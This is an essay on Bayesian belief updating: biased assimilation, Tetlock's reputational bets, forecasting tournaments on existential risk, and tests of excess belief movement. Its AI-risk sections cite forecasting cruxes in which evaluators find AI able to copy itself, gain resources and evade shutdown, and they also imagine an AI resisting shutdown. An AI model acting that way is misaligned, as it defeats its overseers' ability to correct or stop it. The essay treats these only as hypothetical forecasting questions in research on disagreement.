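In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed the death penalty and showed them what appeared to be two studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. Students on both sides thought the study that supported their view was more convincing and better designed. After reading both studies, students on each side said they held their original view more strongly.

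The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence so as to reach a preferred conclusion. Unlike motivated recall, it can affect people who remember their old opinions perfectly. Lord and colleagues proposed that people do this by accepting arguments they agree with at face value and scrutinising the others (described in Edwards, 1996).

Later researchers found stronger evidence for the lopsided ratings than for the movement apart. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. They also found polarisation on capital punishment, but in people's own reports of attitude change, which can be unreliable, as the students who read about spanking showed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that people with moderate views occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed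 evidence. Some of the apparent polarisation came from people who had been neutral and now took a position. Guess and Coppock (2020), whose work included an exact replication of the 1979 study, found no evidence in three large survey experiments that unwelcome information makes people hold their original views more strongly.

Lopsided ratings can also be reasonable. Suppose a supporter is 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and an opponent is only 10% confident. Both think that 70% of studies are sound, that sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones do no better than a coin toss. They read a study that finds no deterrence. By Bayes' rule, the supporter should now give the study a 46% chance of being sound, and the opponent should give it a 79% chance. The supporter has good reason to doubt the study, because it contradicts something she was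 nearly sure of.

But these assumptions don't justify the two readers' beliefs moving further apart. For both readers, the finding is about 3.5 times as probable if the death penalty doesn't deter murder as if it does, so both should become less confident that it does. A second study of the same quality with the opposite result would cancel the first, so both should return to their original levels of confidence.

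Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that unbiased people can nevertheless polarise if they disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose a school with a phone ban confiscates three times as many phones in spring as in autumn. One teacher takes this as a sign that staff are enforcing the ban, and considers the increase twice as probable if the ban raises exam results as if it doesn't. Another takes it as a sign that pupils are ignoring the ban, and considers the increase half as probable if the ban raises results as if it doesn't. If the first teacher starts out 60% confident that the ban raises results and the second 40%, they should end at 75% and 25%.

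Both teachers have followed Bayes' rule, but two teachers who were looking for a flattering interpretation could have reported the same four numbers. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to ask the teachers before the spring what a rise in confiscations would mean, and have them write down their likelihood ratios. They could not then choose an interpretation to suit the result.

### Reputational bets

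The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in this problem in the 1980s, when he watched American political advisers explain away their failed predictions about the Soviet Union. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he recalled that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse embarrassed both sides, but both rationalised their mistakes.

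In papers from 1998 and 1999 and his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described a way to make rationalising harder. Before events unfolded, he asked experts how confident they were in their own understanding of a situation. He also asked how probable various outcomes were if that understanding was correct, and if the most influential rival view was correct instead. He called these commitments "reputational bets". Once the outcome was known, he asked the experts again how confident they were in their understanding.

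The earlier answers determine what the later one should be. Imagine an expert who in 1988 is 80% confident in her view that the Soviet Communist Party is firmly in control. On that view, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the party will lose power within five years. On the rival view, that the system is rotting from within, she thinks there is a 60% chance. When the party loses power in 1991, her confidence in her own view should become:

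0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%

She should therefore lower her confidence by 40 points. If the party had still been in power in 1993, she should have raised it by 10 points, to 90%.

Tetlock compared calculations like this with what experts reported. He also divided experts by thinking style, using a distinction the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. "Hedgehogs" explain events with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and are more comfortable with exceptions. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by an outcome changed their probabilities by about 59% of the required amount, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed theirs in the wrong direction.

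| Expert in the example | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her own stated likelihoods | 80% | 40% |
| Moves as far as Tetlock's average fox | 80% | 56.4% |
| Moves as far as his average hedgehog | 80% | 72.4% |

The expert who stops at 72.4% treated the party's fall as about 1.5 times as probable on the rival view as on her own, but in 1988 she said it was six times as probable. Without that earlier statement, her drop of nearly 8 points might look like an honest concession.

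Tetlock found that experts who had been right were more willing to raise their confidence than experts who had been wrong were to lower it. If people raise their confidence when they are right but don't lower it when they are wrong, it will drift upwards whatever happens, which violates the martingale property.

### "Almost right" and "wrong only on timing"

CXO Advisory's outline of the book lists three defences used by experts who had lost their bets: being off on timing, a close call, and bad luck. Other experts said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had upset a sound prediction. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how well such defences helped experts keep their confidence.

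The experts could reply that some of these defences are correct. A forecaster who says that a government will fall if it loses an election has not been wrong when no election takes place. Experts may also learn things while they wait for an outcome that give them good reasons to revise the likelihoods they first gave, and Tetlock's calculation leaves those reasons out.

A near miss can even be evidence for the view that failed. In 1995 Quebec voted against moving towards independence from Canada by 50.6% to 49.4%. Suppose an expert had believed that Quebec nationalism was strong enough to break up the country, and had given these probabilities:

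| Result | If nationalism is strong enough | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 5% |
| Narrow No | 25% | 10% |
| Clear No | 25% | 85% |

If she records only that Quebec voted No, she should become less confident, because that result had a probability of 50% on her view and 95% on the rival one. But a narrow No was 2.5 times as probable on her view as on the rival one, so recording the margin should make her more confident. Her claim to have been almost right is sound if she gave these numbers in advance. She would also have had to accept that a clear No was 3.4 times as probable on the rival view, so that result would have lowered her confidence more than a No recorded without its margin.

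Under the same table, her opponents should lose confidence after a narrow No, even though they predicted the result. Experts seldom apply the argument to their own correct predictions, a pattern Tetlock summarized in the subtitle of his 1998 paper, "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right".

Timing works similarly. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a theory that gives a regime a 50% chance of falling within five years and a 40% chance of falling in the ten years after that. The rival theory gives it a 10% chance of falling in the first five years. If the regime is still standing after five years, her confidence should drop to 69%, even though the prediction may yet come true. If her theory had given a 90% chance of a fall within five years, her confidence should drop to 31%. How well she can defend the theory by saying the regime may still fall depends on how much probability she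 reserved for later dates.

Bad luck is the weakest of the three because Bayes' rule already allows for it. The rule leaves the Soviet expert 40% confident in her view because she had said the party might fall even if she was right. If she cites bad luck as a reason to stay at 80%, she counts it twice.

Vague questions make all these defences easier to use. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock want forecasting questions to pass "the clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what they meant. "Will the Soviet system weaken?" fails, but "Will the Communist Party lose power by the end of 1993?" comes close to passing.

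### A tournament about the end of humanity

In these examples the outcome was known within a few years. Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have since studied a much longer-range question, whether humanity will survive until 2100.

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Of these, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions about shorter-term events. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

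At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group had persuaded the other much. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while discussing a dozen other questions.

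### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute then tested that explanation through an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants, who included AI safety researchers.

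The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from organisations including DeepMind. Pairs from opposite sides held video calls every two weeks, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

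| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 was released, just before the project started. The project had no control group, so nobody can say how much the medians would have moved if the two sides had never talked.

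As a group, the sceptics hardly changed their forecasts. Five raised theirs, a sixth did so only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The group's median forecast rose slightly, while its mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

A gap of 20 percentage points understates how far apart they still were, because odds are more informative for such small probabilities. Evidence that moved someone from 0.12% to 20% would have to be about 200 times as probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't.

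### Asking what would change their minds

Participants also looked for "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and gave a conditional forecast, meaning what their forecast for 2100 would be if the event happened.

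The researchers didn't ask what people would believe if the event did not happen, because they could work it out. In one of their examples, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance to some worrying discovery about AI, after which her forecast would be 28%. By the martingale property, the forecasts she expects to hold must average 20%:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%

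This gives *x* = 15.7%, her forecast if the discovery never comes. Some answers are incoherent because no valid *x* satisfies the equation. If she had said that the discovery would raise her forecast to 60%, for example, that case alone would have contributed 21 points to an average of 20. The researchers discarded 13 incoherent answers, about 2% of the total.

The property also limits what a sceptic can coherently expect. If her forecast is 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A sceptic with a low forecast must therefore think that strong evidence for the other side will probably never appear.

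The table gives the median answers for six of the events. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: forecast if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
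| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers declare war, lasting at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Most people who have studied the alignment problem accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

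Each side said it would respond most if people it already trusted changed their minds. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. That question would probably drive the two sides further apart, because the median participant on each side thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, and if they don't, concerned participants should become more worried.

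The first event in the table, which involved the work of METR (then called ARC Evals), did most to bring the sides together. But concerned participants disagreed about what it would mean if METR found dangerous AI. Some would be more alarmed because it had arrived sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it in time.

#### Why the expected agreement is so small

The report follows one pair, whom it calls Blake and Yael, through the METR question.

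| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Forecast for 2100 if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Forecast for 2100 if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake each expect their own forecast, on average, to stay the same. Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9%, weighted by her own probabilities. She and Blake can expect to agree more only because they disagree about how likely the discovery is. If they compromise on a probability of about 22% for the discovery, Yael's average falls to 21.9% and Blake's hardly changes. The expected gap between them then shrinks from 22.7 points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement, put the reduction at about 5%.

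The most likely way for Blake and Yael to converge is for evaluators to find none of these abilities and for Yael to become slightly less worried. If evaluators find them, both will become more worried, but Yael's forecast will rise much more, widening the gap to 30 points.

#### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

People may be poor at predicting their own reactions. Participants spent ten minutes or less on most of the questions. When they spent about an hour on the question of two AI-caused disasters in quick succession, the concerned participants' median forecast, assuming the disasters happened, fell from 37% to 17%, so an event that had seemed one of the worst possible signs became mildly reassuring.

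Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because politicians were becoming more interested in AI. One went from 60% to 30%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3.5 against catastrophe. Political interest is not the same as a new policy, so this doesn't directly contradict what they said, but it suggests that people's stated conditions are a rough guide to what will change their forecasts.

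They may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned participant may imagine it defeating a government, while a sceptic imagines a minor laboratory result that only technically counts. Their conditional forecasts could then differ greatly even if they would react identically to any particular incident.

### What has happened since

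Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament turned out. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
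| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat the two groups' forecasts as rival views in one of Tetlock's bets, the Olympiad result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, which is far too high because the outcomes aren't independent. A single mistake about the general pace of AI would have made a forecaster wrong on all of them.

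The experts' lead on AI did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

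The AI results are relevant to only part of the disagreement about catastrophe. In the 2023 collaboration, the median participant on each side already thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Some sceptics argued that AI dangerous enough to end humanity would come later than that, and fast progress weakens this argument. Fast progress does much less to weaken another of their arguments, that killing every human would be very difficult even for a powerful AI.

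The conditional forecasts from 2023 also limit how participants can later interpret progress in AI. On the mathematics question in the earlier table, both groups thought AI was unlikely to find a solution, and the concerned participants thought it less likely than the sceptics did.

They also said that a solution would hardly change their forecasts. If there were one, the median concerned participant's forecast would be 20% and the median sceptic's would be 0.12%. A participant who later cited a solution as a reason for a large change in her forecast would have to explain why she had expected it to be such weak evidence. She might have a good reason, such as having spent only ten minutes on the question. But if she never mentioned the solution, nobody could accuse her of ignoring inconvenient evidence.

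#### Following the same experts over time

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities have also changed, but it is hard to tell from surveys whether the forecasters have learned anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the median forecast as 2061 in a survey of AI researchers published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether the change was a response to progress or part of an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away.

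That habit would violate the martingale property. Someone who knows she will still say "in 20 years" five years from now can foresee that her predicted date will slip by five years, so she should move it now. But the habit can't explain both surveys, because 2061 was 43 years away in 2018. The researchers who answered in 2023 may also have differed from those who answered earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this may help to separate real revisions from noise and to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. Surveying the same people at least rules out a change in respondents as the reason a median forecast moved. The panel would be even more useful if the experts also recorded which events would change their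 forecasts, and by how much.

### Why neither side moved far

The least flattering explanation for the small changes in the 2023 collaboration is stubbornness. Both sides gave special weight to their own allies, as people might if they were defending a group's position. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a change of heart among people they trusted as a sign that important new information had appeared. Someone who trusts superforecasters' judgment would react the same way without being stubborn, so the answers can't show which explanation is right.

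Misunderstanding is less likely to explain the disagreement here than it was in the tournament. In a survey after the project, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. The concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing.

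Perhaps the participants had little to learn. They mostly exchanged arguments, and an argument that someone has already considered has a likelihood ratio of about 1 when she hears it again. This explanation fits the concerned participants, several of whom worked on the subject and lowered their forecasts because of events outside the project. It fits the sceptics less well, since some of them spent dozens of hours reading material that was presumably new to them. They may have found it unconvincing, or already allowed for good arguments they hadn't read.

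The remaining explanation is that the two sides disagree about how to reason about unprecedented events. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. One of them, whom the report calls Teshi, observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while people like him multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for it to survive. The first method produces a low probability of extinction, and the second a low probability of survival.

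Both sides could follow Bayes' rule perfectly from these starting points and remain far apart for decades. Their forecasts for the next thousand years support this reading. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and a collapse in human wellbeing, and the median sceptic gave 30%. They differed much more on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450, so evidence from before 2030 can do little to settle this disagreement.

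These explanations may all be partly true, and may apply to different people. The recorded conditions will make stubbornness easier to detect when the cruxes resolve. The median sceptic said that her forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. If they find this and she stays at 0.1%, she will need a reason. One sceptic, whom the report calls James, gave his reasons in 2023, saying that the abilities might exist only in a very weak form and that finding them would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Because he gave these reasons beforehand, he can use them later without seeming to have invented them to protect his forecast.

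If evaluators find nothing of the kind by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast should fall only from 25% to about 23%, and the median sceptic's should stay at 0.1%. Both sides would then have responded as they said they would, but an observer who saw only those forecasts might conclude that seven years of evidence had not influenced either side.

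## Forecasting tournaments: what a long series of revisions can show

An observer can learn very little about how well someone reasons from only two forecasts. Forecasting tournaments provide far more data, because people revise their answers to many questions over months or years. Researchers usually don't know what a forecaster had read before a particular revision, so they can't say how large it should have been. But they can check whether the revisions as a whole are consistent with Bayes' rule.

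### Comparing movement with certainty gained

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a check that compares belief movement with the fall in uncertainty. Belief movement is the sum of squared changes in a person's stated probability, *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Over any period, a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing her mind should therefore, on average, be becoming more certain.

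In their example, a woman called Abigail raises her probability that the Republicans will win the next presidential election from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, and then lowers it to 44%. Her movement is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or about 0.21. Her uncertainty has gone from 0.228 to 0.246, so despite all that movement she is slightly less certain than when she started. That looks suspicious, though an unusual run of news could have caused it.

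The rule follows from the martingale property in a few lines. Say a person's credence is *p* now and will be *q* after the next piece of news. Her movement minus the fall in her uncertainty is:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

She already knows *p*, so 2*p* − 1 is a fixed number. The average *q* she expects is *p*, so *p* − *q* averages zero, and the whole product does too. The same is true of every later step, and therefore of their sum.

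Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%.

| Coins | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Average | | 3/16 |

For heads then tails, the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16 and always ends at zero, so it falls by 3/16 in every row. Movement averages 3/16 across the four rows, although it doesn't equal 3/16 in any of them.

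The product (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*) is positive when a credence above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so the test detects a habit of drifting back towards 50%. People who overreact to news have this habit, because they reach extreme credences that later news doesn't support. So do people who gradually forget their earlier evidence. People who underreact, or who read new evidence as confirming what they already think, tend to move too little for the certainty they gain. The test can't detect a bad revision that starts from exactly 50%, because 2*p* − 1 is then zero.

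### Forecasters, betting markets and a baseball website

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty warranted, and about 64% of the volunteers individually showed excess movement. The tendency was stable among people who made an above-average number of forecasts. Their excess movement in the first half of a year correlated strongly (0.71) with that in the second half.

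Small errors could produce an excess of 20%. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, each piece of news had a likelihood ratio of 3 for or against the claim. Someone who treated each ratio of 3 as about 3.7 would move roughly 20% too much. So would someone who reacted correctly to the news but gave her earlier evidence slightly less weight each time, so that odds of 9 to 1 became about 8 to 1 before she considered the next item. We can't tell from the overall excess which of these errors the forecasters were making.

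In large betting markets, movement in probabilities was closer to the reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin treated prices on the betting exchange Betfair as probabilities and followed them through 286,257 sporting events. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 4.6%. The excess fell to 1.2% when they removed very small trades, although it was still 16% for American football. A market price reflects many traders' beliefs rather than one person's, and their errors may partly cancel out.

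Fangraphs, a baseball website, calculates each team's chance of winning after every play. Its probabilities were well calibrated but moved 7% less than they should have. Well-calibrated forecasts can still move too much or too little because calibration compares each forecast with the outcome and ignores how the forecasts relate to one another. A forecaster who used only the latest piece of news each day and forgot everything before it could be perfectly calibrated, with the events she put at 75% happening 75% of the time. But her forecasts would keep swinging without her becoming any surer.

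### Small revisions and accurate forecasters

Atanasov studied the same tournament with several of the researchers who ran it. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed 515 forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions. On average, they made two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed their probability by 20 points when they revised it. The superforecasters, who worked in teams, made about five forecasts per question and changed their probabilities by 11 points.

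People who made frequent, small revisions were the most accurate, scoring about half a standard deviation better than the average forecaster. The two habits seem to help in different ways. People who made small revisions were accurate from the start, so they had less to correct, while those who revised often started no better than others but finished better. The frequent revisers logged in more and clicked on more news. Re-entering the same forecast was weakly associated with poor accuracy.

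Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse. Revisions 20 to 30% larger improved them by 0.3%, and 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions. By this measure, forecasters were underreacting slightly, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people should shrink their revisions.

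Yet when the same researchers compared movement with uncertainty, they found too much movement, especially among people who made large revisions. Both results can be correct. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, later lowers it to 20%, and the event doesn't happen. Counting the final step to 0%, her movement is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, which exceeds her initial uncertainty of 0.21. But she would have scored better by lowering her forecast to 5%. If she often starts like this, her problem is overconfident first guesses, and smaller revisions would keep her closer to those guesses.

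Augenblick and Rabin also point out that someone who revises perfectly from a wrong prior can fail their test. Part of the 20% excess may therefore have come from forecasters' starting points rather than their reactions to news.

Training led forecasters to make smaller revisions, though no one had recommended this. Atanasov and colleagues report that about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, took a one-hour course on topics such as using historical frequencies and combining conflicting sources. Their revisions were 12% smaller than those of the other forecasters, and this accounted for about 29% of the course's effect on accuracy. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov gives the example of two polls that show different candidates leading. He writes that a forecaster does better to average them than to trust the one they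 like and dismiss the other, as most people do.

### Revisions that predict the next revision

Economists tested series of forecasts long before these tournaments. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasoned that if a forecast uses all available information, past revisions should not help predict the next one. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated, so one upward revision tended to follow another.

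Suppose an economist tends to follow each revision with another half as large in the same direction. She has just cut her forecast of next year's growth from 3% to 2.6%. If the pattern holds, she will cut it by another 0.2 points next time, then 0.1, and so on, bringing the total cut to 0.8 points. If she knows this, she should forecast 2.2% now.

This pattern suggests that forecasters react to news too slowly, whereas the tournament volunteers revised their forecasts too much. Professional forecasters aren't consistently slow, though, since Broer and Kohlhas found that they revise too much overall. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) discusses series with the opposite pattern, in which revisions tend to reverse earlier ones. These differences make it risky to assume that one's own revisions err in a particular direction.

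Testing for such patterns takes a lot of data. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, used about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982. Clements proposed pooling forecasts of several events when there are only a few forecasts of each.

Nordhaus's test depends on the direction of the last revision, whereas the movement test depends on which side of 50% the person is on. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the movement test was better at detecting the errors they studied. With 100 long series from someone who overreacted moderately, it detected the error 62% of the time, compared with 14% for a simple version of the correlation test. With 10 series, it detected the error only 10% of the time, barely more often than it wrongly flagged a perfect Bayesian (6%). So a person who has followed ten questions closely for a year probably can't learn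 from this test whether she overreacts.

### How little one pair of numbers proves

Suppose the teacher goes from 30% to 70%. Her movement is 0.4² = 0.16, but her uncertainty is 0.21 both before and after, so she has moved a lot without becoming more certain. She could still be reasoning well, because she might have been waiting for a result that would take her to either 70% or 0%. For those two forecasts to average 30%, she must have given the first a probability of 3/7 and the second 4/7.

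| Result | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence rises to 70% | 3/7 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Credence falls to 0% | 4/7 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The two columns balance, as they should. An observer who sees only the rise to 70% sees all the movement in that row but misses the certainty that the other result would have brought.

Even a long series of revisions on one question rarely shows that a forecaster isn't a Bayesian. If a Bayesian starts at 50%, her expected movement (the sum of her squared changes in probability) is at most 0.25, however long she continues. Movement is never negative, so it can't reach 5 more than 5% of the time, because those cases alone would raise the average above 0.25. An observer who sees movement above 5 can therefore reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is a Bayesian at the usual 5% level. To exceed 5, she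 would have to swing between 30% and 70% more than 30 times.

Augenblick and Rabin prove tighter limits of 2.69 and then about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests the true limit is close to 1.31. Eight swings between 30% and 70% would exceed that. These limits also apply to contested questions. If the truth never comes out, some uncertainty remains, so the expected movement is even lower.

No comparable limit exists for too little movement. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a blunder, and he has an even chance of avoiding one. Each day without a blunder, an observer becomes slightly more confident that he will win. If she goes from 50% to 100% in fifty steps of one point, her movement is only 0.005, although her uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. She has done nothing wrong, and she should expect a series like this half the time. Someone who gradually became certain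 for bad reasons could produce the same numbers.

A specific pattern of revisions can be easier to reject than a total amount of movement. In a comment on the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a reader considers someone whose credence repeatedly goes from 20% to 30% and back. By the martingale property, each rise has a probability of at most 20/30. Each fall has a probability of at most 7/8, because her credence that the claim is false goes from 70% to 80%. Ten complete cycles therefore have a probability below 0.5%, although the general limits would allow their total movement of 0.2. The observer has to choose the two levels in advance, because almost any long series will look improbable to someone who picks the pattern afterwards.

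### Random noise in stated probabilities

All these calculations treat the number a person writes down as exactly what she believes. Suppose the teacher's numbers vary at random around her settled opinion, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two of her numbers then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A change from 30% to 37% could easily be noise, and a difference of 14 points or more would occur about one time in twenty even if her opinion had not changed.

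Noise also accumulates in the movement total. If she writes down her credence once a month for a year and her opinion never changes, each of the 11 gaps between entries still adds about 0.005 on average. Her total is then about 0.055, or a quarter of her initial uncertainty, which would make it look as though she had been responding to something.

Augenblick and Rabin checked whether noise could explain the forecasters' 20% excess movement. In their simulation, noise with a standard deviation of roughly 5 points at a credence of 50% raised movement by about 8%. Matching the tournament data would require a standard deviation of about 13 points, which they consider implausible. Rounding to the nearest 5% usually had a small effect, in either direction. They add that random fluctuation in a person's actual beliefs is a failure of rationality, so the test should count it.

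The tournament data can't show directly whether 13 points is too much. Forecasters chose when to revise, often after news arrived or a deadline came closer, so their revisions mix random variation with real changes of mind. After zero, the most common revisions in Atanasov and colleagues' data were 10 and 5 points, which suggests that people think in steps. So a 5-point change may mean only that someone hesitated between two round numbers.

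Indirect evidence also suggests that noise matters. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarises a 2021 paper by Ville Satopää, Tetlock and others, which separated noise from bias and lack of information. Most of the known ways to improve forecasts worked by reducing noise. Training reduced it a little, and working in teams reduced it a lot. Noise here means any variation in forecasts unrelated to the outcome, so these results don't show how closely one person would repeat her own number a week later.

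The teacher could measure that herself by writing down her credence on four different days before term starts, each time without looking at the earlier answers. If they are 25%, 35%, 30% and 30%, she knows a later change of 5 points means little. She can also use the average as her prior. If her noise is 5 points and she averages four answers in September and four in July, the noise in the difference falls from about 7 points to 3.5. This works only if the answers are independent, and someone who remembers writing 30% yesterday will probably write it again today.

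Noise has also misled researchers who apply these tests to language models. *Martingale Score* (He et al., 2025) tested whether a model's initial probability predicts the direction of its revision, which it shouldn't if the model is Bayesian, and found that models tended to become entrenched in their first view as they reasoned. But because of regression to the mean, noise in the initial probabilities can make even a perfectly rational model appear to overreact. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) corrected for this error and had five leading models choose a series of experiments. All five overreacted to new results, most strongly at the first step. The researchers inferred each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and choices, not from stated probabilities.

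### Revisions a person can see coming

A person can find a revision she can predict without making hundreds of forecasts. Joe Carlsmith noticed that people became more worried about an AI catastrophe each time a better model came out, even when they had expected it to be better. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argues that they should have been more worried already.

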